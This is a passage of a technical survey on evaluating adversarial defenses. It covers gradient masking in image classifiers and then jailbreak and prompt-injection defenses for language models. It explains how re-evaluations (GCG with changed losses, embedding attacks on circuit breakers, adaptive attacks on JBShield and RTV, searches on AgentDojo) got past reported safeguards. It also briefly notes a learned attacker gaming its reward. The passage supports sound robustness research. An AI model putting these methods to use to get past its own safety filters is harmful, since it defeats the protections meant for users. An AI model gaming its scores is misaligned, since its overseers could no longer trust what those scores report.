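Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the highest other score. This lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. On the version with a separate classifier, the original attack had raised the highest wrong detector score even when that detector belonged to a class the classifier hadn't predicted. Targeting one class at a time lowered that version's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. In both tests, the defense was allowed to reject 5% of ordinary images.

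### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defense, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, also produced recognizable pictures under unbounded attack. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions and adds noise to each. Small classifiers attached to different layers of the network then produce their own logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them in three steps:

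1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all the logits of that layer.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from all the scores of that class.
3. For each class, output the $k$-th highest score across the layers. The released code uses the third highest.

CrossMax is meant to stop one fooled layer from deciding the result, but it also hides information from an attacker. Take three layers and an image of a cat, with these made-up scores after step 1:

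| Layer | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | -2 | -7 |
| B | 0 | -1 | -4 |
| C | -3 | 0 | -6 |

Step 2 changes only the ship column, to $-3$, $0$ and $-2$. If step 3 outputs the second-highest score in each column, the result is 0 for cat, $-1$ for dog and $-2$ for ship. Raising layer A's dog score from $-2$ to $-1.1$ would bring an attacker closer to "dog", but the output wouldn't change, so the gradient doesn't reflect that progress. The cat output also stays at exactly 0 as long as layers A and B both rank cat first. If the defense averaged the logits instead, every layer would contribute to the gradient.

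Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defense with the released code and reproduced its evaluation with AutoAttack, which left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. These figures are high but not implausible. An unbounded attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features, as also happens with adversarially trained networks. This suggested that an attack could optimize through the defense, but PGD can succeed with perturbations this large while missing closer adversarial examples.

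Two existing tests suggested that the clean checks were misleading. The original attack passed the planted-example test on only 60% of images. In the loss slice, removing the defense's randomness smoothed out most of the spikes but left a pronounced local minimum, so randomness wasn't the only obstacle. However, Zhang and colleagues drew this slice with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example, which an evaluator whose attacks all fail doesn't have.

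The table shows accuracy after each stage of their own attack, on 100 images per dataset at 8/255. From the transfer row onwards, each row adds a stage to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a version with plain averaging | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
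| Adding further PGD steps on the full defense | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Adding restarts | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because running 500 steps reduces the effect of the noise. The transfer attack beat PGD by 21 points on CIFAR-10, and a transfer attack doing better than a direct one is one of the five warning signs. Its surrogate was the same network with CrossMax replaced by an average, so it was almost identical to the target but easier to attack. An independently trained copy, like the one in the k-winners-take-all evaluation, might not have revealed the problem.

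The last two rows are unreliable because this attack measured the budget incorrectly. The error should affect only the stages that continue from earlier adversarial examples, so the EOT row is the last reliable one. The corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The conclusion still holds, since the original evaluation was too high by 51 and 34 points, but the defense is slightly more robust than 3.5% and 0.3% implied.

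### Known tests or a new attack

Zhang and colleagues argue that breaking a defense no longer requires new research ideas. They used only existing techniques and describe the work as rigorously applying known methods until the defense breaks or the attacker runs out of options. The cases above mostly support them:

| Defense | Problem with the original checks | Existing test that exposes it | Accuracy after the best attack |
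|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-space defense | Weak attack | PGD with more steps | 0.28% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Weak attack | More and longer steps | 0% |
| ME-Net | Attacks unsuited to randomness | EOT | 15% and 32% |
| k-winners-take-all | No query attack | Square | 0% and 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Warning misread | Accuracy at a budget of 0.5 | Below 5% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Informative tests not run | Planted examples; transfer from a close surrogate | 11% and 14% |
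| Asymmetrical training | Loss didn't match the goal | None of the five checks | 11% and 37% |

The tests in the third column were identified in hindsight, though. Nearly every row lists a different one, and an evaluator facing a new defense doesn't know which will matter. Square works very well against k-winners-take-all, but an evaluator who relied on it would have found nothing wrong with the hidden-space defense.

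Croce and Hein also observed that researchers who try to follow the published guidelines can still evaluate their defenses incorrectly. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. On 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. A standard attack like this catches many mistakes with little effort, especially those caused by running too few attack steps.

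Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue that no automatic tool is enough to evaluate every defense, because for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defenses they examined, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many defenses that detect and reject adversarial inputs. They therefore recommend that defense papers focus on adaptive attacks and move the results of standard attacks to an appendix.

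Their own study shows the limit of that advice, since nearly all the evaluations they overturned had included an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack on the hidden-space defense lowered its accuracy by only two points. A failed adaptive attack is as ambiguous as any other failed attack. Successful ones need checking too, as the error in the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because known tests and new attacks provide different information. A warning from a known test is enough to reject a reported accuracy, and the test often takes little work. For example, the 60% pass rate on planted examples was enough reason to distrust the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but only a successful attack could help show whether the true accuracy was closer to 50% or 5%. When every known test finds no problem, as can happen with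 imbalanced gradients, the only way left to find an error is to design another attack.

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop looking for stronger attacks. When Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues evaluated asymmetrical training, their best attacks left accuracy at 11% and 37%. They thought a much lower figure was unlikely, partly because both the defense and their attacks were simple. Doubling the number of PGD steps to 200 and using ten restarts also lowered accuracy by only one more point, and unbounded attacks produced recognizable images, as they do on other robust models.

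Ensemble Everything Everywhere has since weakened the last of these reasons, because its images were recognizable too. The other reasons still count, but any such judgement should also consider the field's record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defenses. It names adversarial training as a defense that has held up, though with lower accuracy on ordinary images and little protection against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. A new defense that claims to avoid these drawbacks therefore needs more evidence than a clean set of checks.

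## Adapting the checks to language model defenses

Failed attacks on language models are just as ambiguous. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one anyway. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes several kinds of defense that developers add to this safety training. Some filter the input or output text, for example by rejecting prompts with high perplexity (text to which a language model assigns a low probability). Others work on the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. JBShield searches these for signs of a jailbreak, while circuit breakers retrain the model to disrupt harmful representations before they reach the output. A few change the prompt at random before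 the model processes it.

### How GCG uses the gradient

The best-known gradient-based attack is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a suffix to the request and changes the suffix until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement. For a request $q$, a suffix $s$ and a target phrase $t$, the attack tries to lower the loss

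$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(t \mid q, s).$$

PGD can't work directly on text because text consists of tokens (words and fragments of words), and a token can't change by a small amount. GCG instead computes a gradient as if one token could gradually turn into another, and uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of the suffixes these replacements produce and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

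*ADAPT* (2026) identifies the shortlist's underlying assumption that the gradient predicts how swapping in a token will affect the loss. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls this prediction "by no means an accurate estimation". Because the prediction is rough, GCG has to test the candidates. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) even replaces the gradient with a predicted one that takes less compute, since the attack still uses the true loss to choose the token.

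Gradient masking should therefore hurt GCG less than PGD. With a zero gradient, PGD doesn't move, while GCG shortlists arbitrary tokens and becomes a random search that still keeps improvements. A misleading gradient could hurt GCG more than a zero gradient, because the shortlist could leave out the tokens that would work. If GCG shortlists 256 tokens per position from a vocabulary of 32,000, it ignores more than 99% of the vocabulary at each step.

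Comparing single-step and iterative attacks has no clear counterpart for text. The nearest equivalent of FGSM would replace every suffix token at once using one gradient. Since the gradient is a poor guide even to a single swap, this attack would probably fail on an undefended model too, so its doing worse than GCG would be little evidence against gradient masking. Running an attack for longer is still a useful test of convergence. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raised an attack's success rate from 88.0% to 99.3% by allowing 500 steps instead of 100.

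### Random search needs an undefended baseline

When a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one on an image classifier, masking is a likely explanation. The same result is weaker evidence of masking in a language model, where gradients may give an attack little advantage even without masking. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes discrete optimization against language models as "close to random search". *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports 100% success on Llama-2-Chat-7B using random search, where the best earlier result was 92%. The attack also used a hand-written prompt, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

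Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a perplexity filter. They ran one attack with and without the gradient shortlist, allowing the same maximum number of candidates per step. It succeeded on 88.0% of requests without gradients and 42.7% with them. This would be strong evidence of masking on an image classifier, but they ran the comparison only on the filtered model, so the gradient might have been just as unhelpful without the filter. The three runs with gradients also varied widely, succeeding on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests.

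What the evaluator needs is the same pair of attacks on the defended and undefended models. Let $G$ be the success rate of gradient search and $H$ that of random search. The advantage that gradient search loses when the defense is added is

$$\Delta = (G_{\text{undefended}} - H_{\text{undefended}}) - (G_{\text{defended}} - H_{\text{defended}}).$$

Here is an example with made-up success rates:

| Model | Gradient search | Random search | $\Delta$ |
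|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 90% | 80% | |
| With defense A | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| With defense B | 15% | 60% | 55 points |

Defense A weakens both attacks about equally, as real robustness would, although both attacks could also share a fault. Defense B mostly weakens gradient search, so masking is a good explanation. If both attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time on the undefended model, their success rates can't show which is more efficient, so the evaluator should compare how many candidates each had to test.

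The two attacks also have to differ only in their use of the gradient. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares GCG with a random baseline on the same models. GCG tests 1,280 candidates, 128 in each of 10 rounds, while the random attack gets 500 tries. The random attack also redraws all ten suffix tokens every time, so it can't build on a partial success. If GCG does better, the reason could be the gradient, the extra candidates, or the ability to build on partial successes.

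Filling GCG's shortlist with random tokens and changing nothing else would isolate the gradient's contribution, much as replacing PGD's gradient with noise does for images. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents an open-source framework that makes such swaps easier by letting researchers change one part of an attack and keep the rest fixed. Ben-Tov and Sharif used it to compare 14 search methods with matched amounts of computation.

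### Suffix length and free embeddings

The two budget checks are harder to adapt because jailbreaks have no natural perturbation budget. Rando and colleagues explain that limits on image changes exist because replacing a cat with a dog isn't an interesting attack. A harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so there is no similar reason to limit changes to the prompt.

One substitute is suffix length. If the attacker may use up to $n$ tokens, a larger $n$ can't make the best possible attack worse. Measured success can still level off, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible suffixes by the vocabulary size. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 25 tokens was nearly optimal for their random search, so a flat curve beyond that length would be notable only if success on the undefended model kept rising.

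Allowing prompts of unlimited length doesn't give language models an equivalent of the unbounded test for images. An attacker who can replace an image completely is certain to succeed, but a model that refuses every request has no jailbreak of any length. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks typically stay well below 100% even on undefended models. A failure at unlimited length could therefore come from the search, the defense or the absence of any jailbreak.

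A closer substitute is to let the attacker change the model's embeddings. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else. In an embedding-space attack, the attacker chooses these numbers freely. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes its version as similar to GCG, with the same loss but no search over tokens. If $E$ is the set of embeddings that belong to real tokens, $S$ is the number of added positions and $d$ is the length of an embedding, then

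$$\min_{A \in \mathbb{R}^{S \times d}} \mathcal{L}(A) \le \min_{A \in E^S} \mathcal{L}(A).$$

The best embedding attack reaches a loss at least as low as the best text suffix of the same length. Embedding attacks can also take small steps, so ordinary gradient descent works. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) found them orders of magnitude more efficient than attacks on text.

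No theorem guarantees that an embedding attack will succeed, so this test needs a baseline too. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), attacks on individual requests reached 100% on a cumulative measure of success for every model except Vicuna, where one-token attacks reached 99.4%. A much lower rate on a defended model is therefore suspicious. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) investigated such a result and raised the success rate from below 16% to 100% by changing the optimizer, the starting point and the number of replies they judged. As a control, they ran the new attack on three ordinary models and again reached 100%. The low rate had come from a fault in the original attack, which was very sensitive to its step size.

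If an embedding attack still fails after such repairs but works on the undefended model, masking becomes a more plausible explanation. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because it shows that the gradients lead to harmful replies, but perhaps only from embeddings that no text can produce. The attack also cannot test a filter that reads the prompt, because there is no text for the filter to read.

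Embedding attacks can still help show whether a text attack failed because of the gradients or the search over tokens. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) found a similar contrast between text and image attacks. Text attacks that could change 30 tokens made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time. But PGD attacks on the image input of models that accept both images and text, including some that use Vicuna, always succeeded. Evidently, the gradients were usable and the search over tokens was the weak part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise calls gradient attacks on text brittle because they have to convert embeddings back into tokens.

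### Planted solutions and loss plots

Planted examples also work well for text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues built a test of this kind for GPT-2, a small language model with no safety training. They took openings from Wikipedia and placed up to a million token sequences in front of each, looking for one that made the model continue with a rare word. The attack then had to find any sequence that produced the same word. They therefore knew a solution existed, but only about one sequence in a million would work.

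They tested two gradient-based attacks, ARCA and GBDA, and then gave each more tokens to change than the known solution needed:

| Tokens the attack could change | Tests passed by ARCA | Tests passed by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as the known solution | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Both attacks failed on most of the tests even with ten times as many tokens. Random sampling had found solutions that the attacks missed. This is one of the five warning signs of gradient masking, but GPT-2 had no defense that could have masked its gradients. The random-sampling check therefore also needs an undefended baseline.

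These attacks are now out of date. GCG appeared a month later, and Zou and colleagues used it to make Vicuna produce 88 of 100 target strings exactly, while GBDA failed on all 100. But the test works with any attack.

Testing a defended system this way raises the same problem as testing an image classifier that has a detector. A filter that looks for harmful content may ignore a harmless target word, so an attack could succeed without evading the filter. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. This would also guarantee that a solution exists, but the trigger could be far harder to find than a jailbreak if getting part of it right doesn't lower the loss.

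Loss plots are less useful for text. An evaluator can plot the loss over a slice of embedding space, but almost no point on the slice corresponds to text, and GCG jumps between tokens instead of following the surface. A small gradient is also not always a sign of masking. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) presents a defense that flags prompts where a measure of refusal has a large gradient, and tests it with attacks that try to shrink this gradient. With this defense, a small gradient may mean that the attack is evading the detector.

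### Attacking the wrong system or the wrong tokens

Some failures look like masking but have nothing to do with the gradient. Chen and colleagues measured two of these on the model with the perplexity filter, where their attack reached 88.0% success in 100 steps. In one, they optimized the suffix against the model alone and then tried it on the whole system. Success fell to 8.0% because nothing in the search penalized suffixes that the filter would reject. Evaluators had made a similar mistake with the JPEG defense by removing the compression before attacking.

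The remedy is to score every candidate on the final output of the whole defended system. A filter often provides no gradient, but a search that only compares scores doesn't need one. If a detector provides a gradient, the attack can include the detector in its loss. Derya and Sunar did this against JBShield and reached an average success rate of 46.2%, where the JBShield paper had reported 0%.

The other failure comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose the search returns the tokens "un" and "able". As text, they become "unable", which the tokenizer may read as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the attack optimized. When Chen and colleagues stopped making sure that the tokens used in the search matched those used afterwards, the attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3%.

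In both cases, the loss can fall steadily during the run while the defended system keeps refusing. An evaluator who sees this should convert the suffix to text, split it into tokens again and compare the new tokens with the original ones. Running the model with and without the filter would then show whether the filter is responsible.

Random changes to the prompt make each candidate's score depend partly on chance, so the search may keep the wrong candidate, as Square does on randomized image classifiers. Chen and colleagues' attack left such defenses with more than 60% robustness, even with a suffix of 20 tokens. They doubt this figure because a suffix that long can change the meaning of a request enough to mislead a safety detector. Their reasoning resembles the argument from the grey picture, but without a proof that the attack must succeed. Repeating the attack with the random changes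 held fixed would show whether randomness is the obstacle.

### Target phrases and unreliable judges

GCG optimizes for one opening phrase, but a model may comply in other words. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss on the target phrase stayed high even after GCG had succeeded. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a loss between 0.04 and 0.24 on its ordinary replies to harmless questions, and the loss under GCG never came close to that range. Much of the optimization went into forcing a wording that the model would not normally use.

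They changed the attack to stop forcing this wording and to ignore the end of the target phrase. Success on the same model rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. With only the second change, success was 25.8%, so the forced wording was the larger obstacle. Their method also changes the prompt, so the change in loss may not account for the whole gain. Still, an evaluator could easily have mistaken the original 31.5% for robustness. Random search for the same phrase would face the same obstacle, just as SPSA and PGD both fail when they share a misleading loss.

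Deciding whether an attack succeeded is another source of error. With images, a wrong label is a certain success, so measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true value. With text, a program usually has to judge whether the reply is harmful. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $s$ of requests, and the judge recognizes a share $t$ of the successes but also accepts a share $f$ of the failures, the measured success rate is

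$$\hat{s} = s\,t + (1-s)\,f.$$

False positives can make the measured success rate higher than the true one, so the upper bound no longer holds. They matter most when the evaluator counts an attack as successful if any of several replies is judged harmful. With a 5% chance of a false positive per reply, 20 independent harmless replies would produce at least one apparent success 64% of the time.

Judges can also miss successful attacks. Rando and colleagues warn that a defense whose output filter resembles the judge may get a nearly perfect score, because harmful replies that get past the filter also get past the judge. The attack then appears to fail, as it would with masked gradients, even though it worked. Using a judge unrelated to the filter reduces this risk, and reading some replies by hand gives an estimate of how often the judge is wrong. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies that their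 judge had marked as failures and found that three were successful attacks.

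## What re-evaluations of jailbreak defenses show

When a gradient attack fails on a defended language model, the defense may have masked the gradient. But the search may also be too weak for text, in which case it would do badly without the defense too. Or the defense may really resist, so that few jailbreaks exist within the attack's reach. These explanations predict different results in other runs:

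| Explanation | Same attack on the undefended model | Gradient-free attacks on the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gradient | Succeeds | Succeed |
| Search too weak for text | Fails | May succeed |
| Real resistance | Succeeds | Fail |

The result in the last row can't prove resistance, because all the attacks may share a fault. Bad settings or a badly chosen loss can also produce the result in the first row, so an evaluator has to rule those out before concluding that the gradient is the cause.

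### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, re-examines twelve defenses, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three add or rearrange prompts, three train the model on attacks, four filter text with a separate detector, and two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

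Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense. Their options were a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and GCG. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The learned attacker succeeded on 100% of requests against circuit breakers and in every case tried against StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, whose reported attack success rate was 2% under a fixed set of attacks. Against MELON, one of the two defenses with a hidden test, the search succeeded 76% of the time on one model with no information about the defense and 95% with full information.

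These results refute the reported success rates but give little evidence about gradient masking. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG on only one defense, RPO, which adds an optimized prompt to discourage harmful replies. GCG's 96% success rate against RPO was close to the learned attacker's 98%, so there is no sign of masking. The study has no gradient attack to compare for the other eleven defenses.

Data Sentinel, the other defense with a hidden test, comes closest to showing a warning sign of gradient masking. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, including those made with GCG, which uses gradients. The learned attacker, which is gradient-free, then made the defended system perform the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it could have done on an undefended model. Telling whether GCG failed because of masking or a weak search would require its success rate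 on the undefended system. The learned attacker also scored poorly at first and improved abruptly midway through training, so an evaluator who stopped when the score first leveled off would have reported a robust defense.

Testing an undefended model as a control would have taken almost no extra work and shown that several of the original claims were flawed. The table shows success rates for a fixed attack template and for the search on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants that use tools such as email and calendars. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

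| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

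The fixed attack never works on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a 0% success rate there is no evidence that any defense works. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowers even the fixed attack's success rate by only 2 points. PIGuard and MELON both cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 0%, so the control wouldn't have raised suspicion about them, and only a stronger attack revealed their weakness.

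Some of the differences may reflect real resistance. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and every time without a defense. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, and a filter that blocks that much harmless text will stop some attacks too. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Chance in the choice of the 80 scenarios is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the results also varied a lot between runs of the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini as well.

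On the 29 scenarios that both the human attackers and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison is uneven, because up to 500 people worked on a scenario that the search attempted once. Three participants tried all 29, and only the best of them, at 75%, beat the search. Still, the search missed attacks that existed. It usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so doubling the budget from 400 to 800 would have made it look converged, and independent restarts would have been a better test.

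A defense can still make a difference when human attackers have a perfect collective record. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON reduced the share of human submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%. On GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that expert humans did markedly better than six automated attacks on four defenses. But the humans could spread an attack over a whole conversation, while defenses had mostly faced single-turn attacks. More turns give the attacker more freedom, like a larger perturbation budget, so the gap doesn't show that the automated attacks searched badly within their own limits.

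An attack that appears to succeed needs checking as much as one that fails. During the attack on StruQ, the learned attacker found ways to earn high scores that did not measure the defense's robustness, so Nasr and colleagues verified all their attacks by hand.

### Circuit breakers and the embedding attack

The original evaluation of circuit breakers, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, was broader than most. It included one white-box attack on the input embeddings and another on the model's internal representations. The embedding attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests for one of the two models and 9.6% for the other.

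Those low figures were themselves the warning, and Schwinn and Geisler took them as a reason to check the attack. They concede that the expectation of 100% success, which comes from image classification, may not carry over neatly to language models. Their repairs, made without tuning, had these effects on the success rate:

| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
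|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also judging 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The new optimizer steps by the sign of the gradient and keeps the same learning rate. Together with the new starting point, it accounts for about half of the success that the original attack missed, so the gradient was informative and the original attack used it badly. The other half came from generating a reply after every five steps and counting the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, whereas the original attack judged only one reply. This resembles the silent success that Pintor and colleagues found in image attacks.

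Judging 20 replies per request makes false positives more likely. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies from the runs and found one false positive, but other replies to that same request were harmful. The 100% figure is therefore probably close to right.

The attack failed because it was badly configured. None of the three explanations applies, since the gradient wasn't masked, the attack had no tokens to search over, and the model wasn't robust. A test on the undefended model alone might not have revealed the problem, because settings that work on one model can fail on another.

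*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compares two objectives for the text attack GCG. The usual one targets a fixed phrase of agreement, while the new one rewards harmful replies however the model words them. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23% on 200 requests, and it reached 50% on a subset. Part of the apparent robustness therefore came from the target phrase. Comparing losses, the test that exposes imbalanced gradients in image classifiers, would have clearly indicated that the defense was weaker than it appeared.

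GCG also often fails on this model without circuit breakers. Yang and colleagues measured a 31.5% success rate for the standard attack on undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But if the two evaluations are roughly comparable, the drop from 31.5% to 2% suggests that circuit breakers do make short suffixes harder to find.

The learned attacker's 100% success rate doesn't show whether such suffixes exist, because the attacker writes whole passages of ordinary language, while GCG was limited to 20 tokens. Circuit breakers clearly don't stop jailbreaks in general, but they may still offer some real resistance to 20-token suffixes. Nobody has shown that GCG's remaining failures come from masking.

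### Upper and lower bounds on randomized defenses

Chen and colleagues ran one strong attack on seven defenses and three undefended models. The attack changes one token at a time, as GCG does, but without the gradient, because using it had made the attack worse in their tests. The table gives measured robustness on 50 harmful requests. The deterministic defenses are a perplexity filter and three that add text to the prompt.

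| Model | No defense | Four deterministic defenses | Random token replacement | Random masking | Random character changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0% | 0% | 82% | 86% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% to 2% | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 82% | 80% | 64% |

A program identified refusals by their typical wording, and any other reply counted as a success for the attack. A figure of 0% means that the model stopped refusing, but not necessarily that it gave harmful help. By this measure, the four deterministic defenses added practically nothing against this attack.

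The attack may have failed on the randomized defenses because they really resist it or, as Chen and colleagues suspect, because the candidates' scores were noisy. Masked gradients can't explain the failure, because the attack doesn't use gradients. A search too weak for text can't explain it either, because the same search succeeded on every request without a defense. Noise is a more likely explanation if the search sampled each candidate only a few times, so the natural next test would be to average more samples per candidate.

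They also approached the problem from the other side, with proofs that give a lower bound on robustness. The idea is easiest to follow for random masking. Suppose a detector judges many copies of a prompt $x$, hiding each token with probability $\beta$ in each copy, and let $g(x)$ be the share of copies it flags as harmful. An attacker replaces $d$ tokens, giving $x'$. With probability $\beta^d$, the masking hides all the replacements, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without them. So

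$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d).$$

Suppose the masking hides 90% of tokens and the detector flags every masked copy of the original prompt. If an attacker replaces six tokens, the detector will still flag at least 53% of copies, which is enough for a majority vote. That guaranteed minimum drops to 48% after seven replacements and 12% after twenty.

Chen and colleagues worked out guarantees for masking and for random replacement. With random replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o withstood any change of 2.02 tokens on average, and one based on Llama-3-8B withstood 6.41 tokens on average when the attacker could change only a suffix. These guarantees hold against every possible attack, so they are the only firm evidence of real resistance among these re-evaluations. But they apply to the detector's averaged verdict and cover far fewer tokens than the 20 that the attack was allowed to change.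 At 20 tokens, the true robustness of these defenses could be anywhere between near zero and the measured values of 62% to 88%.

### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield's developers tested it against a version of GCG adapted to the defense and reported an attack success rate of 0%. According to Derya and Sunar, the developers didn't describe the attack's loss in detail or release its code. Standard GCG also failed in Derya and Sunar's own experiments.

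They kept GCG's search and its gradient shortlist, and changed only the loss. A loss that ignored the detector reached a success rate of at most 6.1%. One that considered only the detector ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on its weights. A loss that combined both aims reached up to 53.4% in the main tests, and 30.7% against a version of JBShield that also alters the model's internal state. When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of example prompts, the highest rates rose to 64.1% and 38.0%, respectively. Since the successful attack used the same gradients and search, neither masking nor a weak search explains the earlier failures. Those attacks failed because they used the wrong loss, which the large differences in success rate between losses would have revealed.

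Derya and Sunar calculate success rates only over the requests for which the attack produced a suffix, so their percentages are slightly too high to compare with other work. In the test that gave 53.4%, the attack produced a suffix for 88 of 100 requests and succeeded on 47, which is 47% of all requests. Calculated over all requests, their average falls from 46.2% to about 43%.

They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It summarizes a prompt in 15 numbers, one for each of the last five tokens at three layers of the model. Each number measures how closely the model's internal state lines up with a direction associated with refusal. RTV flags a prompt if its numbers are far from those of both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts made to defeat JBShield. With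 the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them.

That test used an attack designed for another defense. Derya and Sunar also designed two attacks against RTV, with full knowledge of how it works, and these succeeded on 4% and 7% of 100 requests. They report that the stronger attack needed 13 times as many iterations as the attack on JBShield. This ratio mostly reflects the limit of 600 iterations, which most runs reached without succeeding. Successful runs took 181 iterations on average.

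The white-box attack got past the detector only 7% of the time, but other results in the paper make that figure hard to accept as a measure of robustness. RTV missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, an older attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and 28% of those from another attack, AutoDAN. PAIR wasn't designed with RTV in mind. It rewrites the whole prompt while the white-box attack adds a suffix, so this isn't strictly a violation of the black-box check. Getting past the detector also doesn't guarantee a harmful reply. Still, the 42% is more relevant to a defender who cares about jailbreaks of any form.

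The loss in the adaptive attacks may also contain an error. The attack minimizes a refusal term plus

$$\frac{\lambda}{d^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the prompt's distance from the harmless prompts, $\lambda$ is a weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The paper describes this term as pulling the prompt towards the harmless ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, however, the term is about 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 0.001 at a distance of 10, so minimizing it pushes the prompt away. In a pilot with five weights from 0.1 to 5, the smallest worked best, which is what one would expect if the term hindered the attack.

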